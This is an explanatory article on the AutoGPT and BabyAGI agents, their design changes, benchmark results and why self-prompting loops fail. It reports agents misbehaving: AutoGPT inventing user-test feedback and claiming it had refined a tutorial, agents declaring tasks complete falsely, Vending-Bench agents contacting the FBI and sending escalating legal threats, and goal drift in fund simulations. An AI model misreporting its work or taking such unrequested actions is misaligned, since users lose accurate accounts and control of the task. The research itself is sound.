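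Because AutoGPT had no queue, it never built up a backlog as BabyAGI did, and it could drop a plan as soon as a search result showed that the plan was pointless. However, a long project depended on the model repeatedly restating its plan correctly within a few hundred tokens of recent history.

In the discussion below *Auto-GPT v0.4.3*, the announcement of a later release, one user described writing a plan for AutoGPT in a separate document and telling the program to check it frequently. The results were sometimes impressive, but the program did not consistently follow the same steps, even with the same document and an empty memory.

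### How AutoGPT got BabyAGI's agents

In the April 2023 version of AutoGPT, a single call to the model produced the thoughts, the plan and the next command together. Many explanations of AutoGPT describe a different program. Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, an explainer on IBM's website, describes a workflow in which AutoGPT builds a "task creation agent" to split the user's goal into tasks. A "task prioritization agent" then checks whether the tasks are in a workable order, and task execution agents carry them out. This is BabyAGI's scheme with some additions.

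The explainer also mentions GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so at least this version of the text is from more than a year after the two programs came out. AutoGPT's developers had deleted the code for managing its original helpers long before then.

Anyone who believed descriptions like this would expect to find those agents in the source code. In a GitHub discussion, *Need help identifying parts of the source code implementing task decomposition*, a user studying AutoGPT's architecture asked which modules divided tasks into subtasks and what "criteria or algorithms" ranked them. The only person to reply substantively called this "a huge question that covers much of autogpt", linked to one file and invited the user to do the research and add it to the documentation. A second user with the same question asked whether the first had found an answer, but the page shows no reply.

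In the April 2023 program, the model did both while filling in the "thoughts" fields, with no prescribed method. The code had changed by the time of the discussion. AutoGPT's release notes for version 0.5.0 list a change called "Agent loop v2: Planning & Task Management", so by then the developers were at least working on more explicit planning, though nobody in the discussion mentioned this.

No source explains how the mix-up started, so this explanation is inference. The two programs became famous within days of each other, and journalists often covered them together. People also used BabyAGI's three-agent diagram to illustrate AutoGPT, whose own loop is harder to draw because most of it happens inside one model call.

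AutoGPT also had features that made the description plausible. It could start agents, although they had no fixed roles, and it printed a bulleted plan that looked like a task list. From version 0.3.0, it could turn a user's request into goals before the run began. A reader who knew about these features and had seen BabyAGI's diagram could easily combine the two systems into one design. Later writers may have copied the description from one another without reading the code.

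### Changes during 2023

AutoGPT changed quickly, and most changes moved decisions from the model to the scaffold or the user. A new way of setting goals, however, gave the model more autonomy and made runs less predictable, because users no longer had to state their goals precisely. According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, from version 0.3.0 a user could type something like "make pong" and let the program write its own starting prompt. *Decoding Auto-GPT* gives the example of a vegan chocolate recipe, for which the program created an agent called RecipeGPT with its own goals.

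The same release added a summary of the run so far, which the program updated after each interaction. It began with "I was created". Until then, the model had to decide what to save to a file, and the memory search determined which earlier events were returned to the prompt. With the summary, every prompt included some account of the whole run. This made the model's information more consistent, but a mistake in the summary could persist for many cycles.

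Version 0.4.0 removed support for the Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate vector databases, and temporarily for Redis, another storage system. This left only a memory file on the user's own computer. The change came before OpenAI made GPT-4 generally available to developers in July 2023. Work on a new memory system had made the old connections incompatible, and the developers wanted to simplify their work. They still hoped to build a better form of retrieval, so their decision is weak evidence that agents don't need vector databases. The change removed some ways of storing and searching a long history, but also left fewer components that could affect a prompt. AutoGPT's *Memory* repeatedly warns that all four systems are gone, but still gives instructions for setting up each one and names Redis as the default for some users.

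Other releases narrowed the model's choice of commands. Version 0.3.1 let users disable whole categories of commands, and version 0.4.0 let them specify which shell commands to allow or block. Version 0.4.3 removed the commands for analysing code, improving code and writing tests, and stopped offering the model commands that the user's settings ruled out. It also added support for OpenAI's function calling, in which the model returns a command's name and arguments in a separate field instead of in ordinary text. This reduced formatting errors, so fewer replies needed repair.

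According to the release notes for AutoGPT 0.4.4, GPT-4 would choose commands by default, and GPT-3.5 would do simpler jobs such as summarising. This improved the quality of the choices without reducing the options. Version 0.4.5 then removed a component listed in the changelog as the "dead agent manager", apparently the unused remains of the helper system. Without the helpers, the model could no longer delegate, but its decisions were in a single sequence that was easier to follow.

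In version 0.5.0, each task got its own folder for files, so by default an agent no longer came across notes from earlier tasks, whether useful or misleading.

### The AutoGPT Platform

A much bigger change came on 24 September 2024, when Richards (2024) announced a new product in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*. The original agent stayed in the repository as "AutoGPT Classic". AutoGPT's overview describes an agent on the platform as "essentially an automated workflow that you design".

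AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* describes how a user builds an agent by placing blocks on a canvas. Each block performs a single action, such as generating text, calling an outside service or processing data. The user connects the outputs of some blocks to the inputs of others, and data flows along these connections when the agent runs. Each connection point accepts a particular type of data, so the user can't connect an output to an incompatible input.

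Suppose someone wants a daily summary of news about GPT-4. In 2023 they would have typed in that goal, and the model would have chosen whether to search, save a file or start a helper. On the platform, they could instead connect a search block to a text-generation block and then to an output. The model would write the summary but would not choose the next step. A workflow like this can't switch to a better source partway through unless its designer has built in that option.

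The platform also handles errors differently. AutoGPT used to send an error message to the model and rely on it to respond sensibly. A block on the platform has a separate output for errors, and the user decides in advance whether to show the error or send it to a fallback. The overview's claim of "Predictable Execution" is reasonable for the order of steps, but a language model inside a block can still give different answers to the same input.

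By late November 2026, the company had partly returned to letting models decide. AutoGPT now advertises a team of AI "experts" for jobs such as sales and research, led by an assistant called Otto. According to its home page, Otto delegates work to the right specialist and reports back. Users don't need to build a workflow first, but the visual builder remains for those who want "precise workflow control".

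The platform's documentation also describes AutoPilot, a chat assistant that can build a workflow from a description. The model makes many of its choices before the run, when it selects and connects the blocks, and the user can inspect the workflow in the builder before starting it. The old "No user assistance" rule is also gone. AutoGPT's *AutoPilot* explains that the assistant will ask for any missing inputs or login details before it runs an agent.

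## How well did these agents perform when tested?

AutoGPT did poorly in most tests from 2023, and its results depended heavily on the model it used. Agents built on its design and running on GPT-4 bought the right product in about a quarter of simulated shopping tasks and completed almost half of a set of simulated household tasks. On GAIA, a set of questions that people can usually answer in under twenty minutes, AutoGPT got fewer than one in twenty right. None of these tests included BabyAGI, so the evidence about it comes from people who tried it.

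### A journalist's trials

In spring 2023, Avram Piltch tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for the technology site Tom's Hardware and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". In his most successful AutoGPT run, he asked for a three-page website for a fictional web design company. The goals he gave it included writing a privacy policy that said the company collected no user data, and stopping once the files were finished.

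After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had produced all three pages. However, the privacy policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the data the company might collect, and the home page advertised a team of experienced developers that didn't exist. Piltch admitted he had told the program very little about the company. He thought a human designer would have asked for more, but AutoGPT's fixed prompt instructed the model to expect no help from the user.

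In another run, AutoGPT wrote a tutorial on the Windows 11 Start menu. The model proposed testing its draft on a group of users, and Piltch approved the step to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had used their feedback to refine the tutorial, although the text had barely changed. No command in AutoGPT's April prompt could recruit test users, so the feedback was made up, like the weather data in LangChain's first BabyAGI run.

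Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. He eventually stopped it from the keyboard. One would expect such restarts when the model rewrites the whole list on every cycle. The individual tutorials were slightly more detailed and accurate than AutoGPT's, so the executor arguably worked better than the rest of the program.

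### Shopping and household tasks

A few sessions are too few to estimate a success rate. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) measured one by running AutoGPT's loop with four language models in two simulated environments.

The first environment, WebShop, simulates an online shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size for under $160, and can search, click and buy. It succeeds only if its purchase matches the request on product, attributes, options and price. The second, ALFWorld, simulates household chores in text. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it on the countertop, and the agent must work out how to heat it.

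Yang and colleagues entered each request as AutoGPT's goal and made each possible action a command. They also put one to three worked examples in the prompt, because the agents did badly with instructions alone. AutoGPT's users in April had no such examples, so these scores probably overstate how well the program worked for them. For comparison, the team also ran *imitation models*, smaller models that other researchers had trained to copy demonstrations in each environment.

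| Agent | WebShop: bought the right item | WebShop: bought anything | ALFWorld: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-4 | 24% | 68% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT loop with Claude | 14% | 96% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 86% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT loop with Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation model | 22.7% | 100% | 30.6% |
| Always buy the first search result | 6% | 100% | not tested |

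GPT-4's lead over the imitation model in WebShop is too small to mean much. To save money, the researchers used only the first 50 requests, so 24% is 12 correct purchases, and the imitation model averaged just over 11. With a success rate *p* and *n* tasks, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points, several times the gap between them. On the other hand, the imitation model could take up to 100 steps per purchase and the AutoGPT agents only 20. The ALFWorld result is much firmer. GPT-4 solved 65 of 134 games and the imitation model 41, again with a higher step limit for the imitation model (50 against 35).

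Success rates also don't distinguish between buying the wrong item and buying nothing. With GPT-4, the agent bought something in 34 of the 50 shopping tasks, and 12 of those purchases were right and 22 wrong. The imitation model always bought something and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a real shopper might prefer an agent that buys nothing to one that buys the wrong thing. They nevertheless concluded that AutoGPT had shown its potential for practical use, which seems generous given how many of its purchases were wrong.

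In ALFWorld, the agent with GPT-3.5 had a completion rate of 87%, apparently the share of games it declared finished, but it had solved only 7.5%. On these figures, the unchecked "task_complete" command was a serious weakness. (Getting stuck was not peculiar to self-prompting, though. In one game the imitation model repeated "go to cabinet 4" more than ten times in a row.)

### GAIA

WebShop and ALFWorld are closed environments with a short list of actions. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions designed to require an assistant to use the open web, read files and combine what it finds. Each question has one short correct answer, and the paper sorts them into three levels by roughly how many steps and tools a person needed. One of the easiest requires finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website.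 A person answered it in eight minutes, mostly by clicking through search results.

The researchers tested AutoGPT running on GPT-4, GPT-4 without tools, and GPT-4 with *plugins*, ChatGPT add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation. The overall scores below weight each level by its number of questions.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall | Average time, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
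| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | 6.8 minutes |

AutoGPT correctly answered about 22 of the 466 questions, only one of them above level 1. At level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 without tools, and it took slightly longer than people while getting nearly every question wrong. Mialon and colleagues called the results disappointing. They suspected that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used when calling GPT-4 were the cause, but did not test this. They also found its output much longer and harder to interpret than GPT-4's. Craig Swift, one of the paper's six authors, worked at AutoGPT, which makes a careless or hostile test less likely.

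The 15% score partly reflects a researcher's judgment, because the researcher picked the plugins that seemed most useful for each question, whereas AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. The human score comes from the same people who checked the questions, and the team repaired or removed questions on which they disagreed. That would raise the score somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between 92% and 4.7%.

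### What a run cost

Users paid OpenAI for every token in the prompt and the reply. In spring 2023, standard GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. A step with 4,000 tokens in and 500 out, which is a little more input than AutoGPT's default settings allowed, therefore cost

4 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.15

and a run of 50 such steps cost $7.50. Four-fifths of this went on the prompts. GPT-3.5 cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, so the same run would have come to about 45 cents. This matches Piltch's estimate in Tom's Hardware that a request might use only part of a penny.

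Failed runs cost money too, so cost per success is a fairer measure. If each of the 20 steps allowed in WebShop cost $0.15, an attempt would cost up to $3. At a 24% success rate, each correct purchase would cost up to $12.50, not counting the price of the 22 wrong items.

### Was the model or the loop the limit?

Yang and colleagues tested the same loop with different models. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 65 games with GPT-4 and 10 with GPT-3.5. AutoGPT used GPT-3.5 by default in mid-April 2023, so many early users probably saw performance closer to the GPT-3.5 result.

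The researchers also added suggestions from the imitation model to the prompt at each step. In WebShop, the suggestions were fairly good, and adding five per step raised GPT-4 from 24% to 32% and GPT-3.5 from 12% to 23%. In ALFWorld, the suggestions were often repetitive or irrelevant. Adding one per step raised GPT-4 slightly, to 51.5%, but lowered GPT-3.5 from 7.5% to 3%, often because it got stuck on the repeated advice. AutoGPT's loop kept adding text of mixed quality to the prompt and relied on the model to ignore the bad parts, which GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

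Vicuna's zeros are harder to interpret. For WebShop, Yang and colleagues report that this small open-source model could not produce replies in the required format, so the scaffold had no command to run. Because of this mismatch between model and scaffold, the WebShop score is almost no evidence of whether Vicuna could choose a sensible product.

On the GAIA benchmark, by contrast, GPT-4 scored three times as high with hand-picked plugins as it did inside AutoGPT. Some of the difference came from having a person pick the plugins, but GPT-4 could clearly do more than it did inside AutoGPT.

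Later tests with better controls support the same point. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton, tests combinations of models and scaffolds on the same tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% on GAIA in Princeton's general-purpose scaffold and 30.9% in another called HF Open Deep Research, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. The worse result also cost two and a half times as much. On a set of software repairs, the model scored 34% in the same general-purpose scaffold and 68% in one designed for such work.

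The choice of model still affects scores within a single scaffold. The page for *HF Open Deep Research* lists fifteen model configurations, with GAIA scores from 19.4% to 62.8%. But the order of the models changes between scaffolds, and no single ranking of models or scaffolds would predict both of the following results. In HF Open Deep Research, o4-mini (high reasoning), a smaller OpenAI model, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 25 points. In the general-purpose scaffold, o4-mini lost to it by 20 points.

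Some of these gaps may come from technical faults. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the logs of three other benchmarks and found obstacles such as crashing browsers and missing files in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A low score can therefore mean that a model and scaffold don't work well together, as with Vicuna. AutoGPT's GAIA result may have had a similar cause, but a better connection to GPT-4 would not have brought it close to the human score, since GPT-4 with plugins reached only 15%.

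### Agents since 2023

GAIA is now close to solved. On an earlier version of Princeton's leaderboard page, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4 ranked first with 64.8%. It scored 42% at level 3, where every system in the 2023 table scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later led Princeton's *HAL* with 74.5%, in a run that cost $178 for 165 questions, or about $1.45 per correct answer. The team has since stopped adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. Steel.dev, which tracks results published elsewhere, listed a best score of 92.4% in April 2026, about the same as the human score from 2023.

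These figures are not strictly comparable with AutoGPT's 4.7%. Princeton uses only GAIA's 165 public validation questions, whose answers have been online since 2023. Models may have seen the answers in training, or agents may find them during a test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on another web benchmark in which an agent located the official answer online. Still, leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

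The newer agents also made mistakes along the way. On two of the benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues examined, almost every run included failed tool calls, even among the successful runs. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their work, for instance by writing tests or comparing search results, also did better. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably leave more room for both correcting and checking. AutoGPT's format called only for written self-criticism, and nothing in its loop required the agent to check its work in these ways.

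Companies now use agents for work that takes people hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates differed by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's figures for its own agents, on tasks its staff chose to hand over, so they don't give a success rate for research work in general.

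Spending has grown along with the tasks. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000. A $7.50 AutoGPT run was cheap by comparison, but users paid for it themselves and usually got nothing they could use.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and graders apply the same standards as for human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the two leading models each met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

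A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. The two leaders roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index didn't reflect their 17-point gap in real work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. These results are a good reason not to read 92% on GAIA as human-level performance in an office.

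It is unclear from this evidence how much of the improvement since AutoGPT came from better scaffolds, because the models and their training also changed. Developers now train models specifically to use tools and work through long tasks, whereas GPT-4 had to follow AutoGPT's command format from a description in the prompt. Over the same period, scaffolds gained longer histories, better tools and more reliable ways to read a model's commands.

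A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes by testing a current model in AutoGPT's 2023 scaffold and the original GPT-4 in a current scaffold on the same questions. Only the first test is still possible, because GPT-4 is no longer available.

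## Why is a self-prompting loop hard to predict?

A self-prompting loop is hard to predict because the model's output becomes part of its later prompts. One mistake, or even an unusual search term, can affect every step that follows. Long runs would often fail even without this feedback, because they have many steps that can go wrong.

### Compounding errors

Suppose that every step of a run succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and that a single mistake ruins the run. The probability of getting through *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. To find how long a run can be if it is to succeed with probability *s*, set *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and solve for *t*:

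*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

On these assumptions, a 50-step AutoGPT run would succeed about 8% of the time if each step had a 95% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each step had a 99% chance. An agent that looks reliable over three or four steps can therefore still fail most 50-step runs.

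These assumptions are doubtful, though, partly because agents can repair mistakes. If an agent fixes a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, the rate is 1%, so the agent gets through 69 steps, rather than 14, about half the time. The value of *r* depends on the work. An agent can redo a badly worded search in one extra step, but it can't take back an email it has sent. AutoGPT's error messages made some repairs possible, but it gave no message when a command worked and the content was wrong.

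The error rate may not be constant either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take longer for a person to complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that a run that hasn't failed yet always has the same risk of failing in the next minute of work. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Ord later abandoned this idea and concluded from newer analyses that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

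That would be good news for long runs, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't infer it from a curve like METR's. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. On the first step, the average failure rate is about 5%. By the twenty-first step, most of the hard runs have failed, so the rate among the remaining runs is only 1.2%, even though no task has become safer. Zhao proves that the same curve could occur even if the risk rises within every task.

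Zhao also tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The longer lists the models had to work from caused the largest part of this drop. So *p* isn't fixed for a given model and type of step, and a success rate measured on short tasks will probably overestimate success on long ones.

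### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about why accuracy falls during a run. The paper tests whether models can carry out a long plan, without also testing whether they can make one. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

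All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run. By the formula above, this is an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, though the actual accuracy started higher and declined. The models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of them, but they made errors when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

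Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy declined just because the prompt was getting longer. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the whole history was correct, bigger models did better, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the very large models. The prompts were equally long in each case, so the errors themselves must have lowered accuracy.

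*Self-conditioning* is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. This probably happens because training teaches a language model to produce plausible continuations, and a wrong total is a plausible continuation of a page full of wrong totals. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why increasing model size alone didn't solve the problem.

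Reasoning did solve the problem, at least for this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate on turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train such models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The test setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn largely afresh.

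AutoGPT had neither advantage, because GPT-4 was not trained to reason in this way and its written thoughts stayed in the history. In the running-sum experiments, models that merely followed an instruction to write out their steps still made more errors when their history contained errors.

Telling models to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models soon ran out of context. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. AutoGPT's instruction to criticise itself constructively was a vaguer version of this one.

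Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, because its input then contained fewer old errors. AutoGPT's tiny history had a similar effect by accident. However, the running sum requires only the previous total, while researching suppliers also requires the names found twenty steps ago. AutoGPT's memory search could return those names, but it could just as easily return old mistakes.

Keeping a running sum is much simpler than managing a business, so Sinha and colleagues also read another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run could not recover. These percentages are rough, since the notes don't always show whether an agent repeated a mistake because the mistake was in its prompt or because it never had the ability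 to do that step.

### Interference from other text

The history can do harm even when it contains no errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to add two numbers, copy some text, flag the record code if it had appeared before, and write how many records it had processed so far. Counting was the easiest part, and the model made no counting errors in 20 runs.

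Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the additions were about as accurate as before. A useful block listing the codes already seen also made the count wrong in all 20 runs, even though it reduced the errors it was meant to prevent. This matters for agents because scaffolds routinely add text that might be useful, such as AutoGPT's retrieved memories and web results.

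In another test, Serval secretly raised the count in the model's history by 10. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a line stating the true count preceded every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The same reminders also protected the count from irrelevant text. Over 200 records, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without them and in none with them. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one after their first counting error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

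In practice, the scaffold should track whatever ordinary code can track and repeat it to the model often. This has limits, because the reminders in the experiment came from a program that always had the right answer. A scaffold can count steps or add up money spent, but it can't reliably report which supplier is honest. AutoGPT's later running summary wasn't a reliable source for this either, because the model wrote it. The experiment also covered one artificial task and one family of models, so the exact failure rates won't carry over to other agents.

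### Lost history and repetition loops

Early steps eventually drop out of an agent's prompt, and an agent that has lost the record of a search may well repeat the search. Keeping the record doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In the second half of the ledger task, Serval's model missed 4 of 100 repeated codes when the first appearance was 5 or 40 records back, and 20 of 80 when it was 150 records back, though the whole history was still in the prompt. BabyAGI had a harder problem because its task-creation prompt contained no list of finished tasks.

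Repetition can also cause more repetition. If an agent's last five replies are nearly identical, a sixth like them is the most obvious continuation. If the command keeps returning the same result, the next prompt hardly differs from the one before, and nothing in it points towards a different action.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) recorded large differences between runs of the same model. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email, filling the machine and setting prices. It started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and also had a run with no sales.

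The bad runs often began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning, when they were due later in the day. Its attempt to fill the machine failed, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed in one run, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. The scaffold kept sending the same reminder to continue by using its tools, which gave the model no new information.

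Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns very well. The scaffold gave the models only the last 30,000 tokens of history, so early messages dropped out. But Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Nine averages from five runs each are too little data to rule out some effect of forgetting, but the transcripts suggest that the agents failed because they misread their situation and then treated their own earlier messages as evidence for the misreading.

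A derailed run can recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped running its business and spent hundreds of messages on other things, including a story about itself, before the date on a delivery email led it to start selling again. An observer who stopped the run at message 900 would have recorded it as beyond recovery.

### Goal drift

An agent can also work competently while gradually moving away from the goal it was given, which is called *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one common form, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal through actions that each look reasonable. This happened on a small scale in BabyAGI's weather run with a search engine, where each new data source was relevant but the agent kept putting off the report. Both BabyAGI and AutoGPT repeated the user's goal in their prompts, so an agent can drift even when the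 goal is still in its prompt.

The first controlled study of goal drift was *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). Its agents managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The agents then received emails and news articles that promoted the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. The drift score is the share of the budget an agent invests in line with its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

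Given a plainly stated goal, four 2024 models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" substantially reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back, even when the profit phase took 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones, so checking only their latest purchases would have missed much of the drift.

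Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction probably did not cause it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as they copy wrong totals in the running-sum task. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

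Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when each model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully, so reasoning gave less complete protection here than it did for running sums. In the hardest version, with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to perfect behaviour within ten steps.

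Inherited drift is a realistic worry because agents often continue another agent's work or resume their own saved runs. The drift was much milder in a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room and most models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues think it was milder because the choices were simpler, though the emergency room runs also differed in length and in the values at stake.

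Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered that level. Together with the fund experiments, this suggests that reminders are useful but won't reliably correct a run whose history is already full of the wrong behaviour.

### Sensitivity to small differences

Even if a user entered the same goals twice, the input to the two AutoGPT runs was never exactly the same, because the scaffold put the current date and time in every prompt. Search results also changed as websites changed.

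Agents can also act differently across runs on the same input. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. The agents could search, open a passage or give an answer, and the passages never changed. Over ten runs of the same question at a sampling temperature of 0.7, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. In a smaller test, setting the temperature to zero removed the variation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 sequences over five runs.

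In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), 60% of the divergence between repeated runs began in the first two steps. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency of 0.87 out of 1, but they were less consistent (0.69) in what they entered into those tools. For example, two runs might both begin with a web search but use different search terms. This inconsistency was 28% worse for vague tasks than for structured ones, so it is likely to affect goals like "increase net worth".

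Even when agents used identical tools, their written replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. These differences hardly matter in an ordinary chatbot, but in a self-prompting loop the wording becomes part of the next prompt, so an otherwise harmless difference in phrasing at one step can lead to a different action at the next.

The user's wording also matters. In the fund experiment, the original prompt had seemed clear enough to its writers, but GPT-5-mini did not fully recover from inherited drift until Menon and colleagues spelled out that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

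### Unpredictable paths and unpredictable outcomes

An agent may take a different route every time and still arrive at the same answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure the two separately. *Trajectory consistency* compares the actions in repeated runs. *Outcome consistency* depends only on how often the agent succeeds at a task. If the success rate is *q*, the score is

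(2*q* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0 for predictability, the lowest possible score, and one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because its outcome is completely predictable.

Mehta's results show that consistency and correctness don't always go together. In the table, a task has few paths if its ten runs produced one or two different sequences of actions, and many paths if they produced four or more. "Right" and "wrong" describe the most common answer across those runs.

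| Model | Few paths, right | Few paths, wrong | Many paths, right | Many paths, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 5.5% | 38% | 14% |

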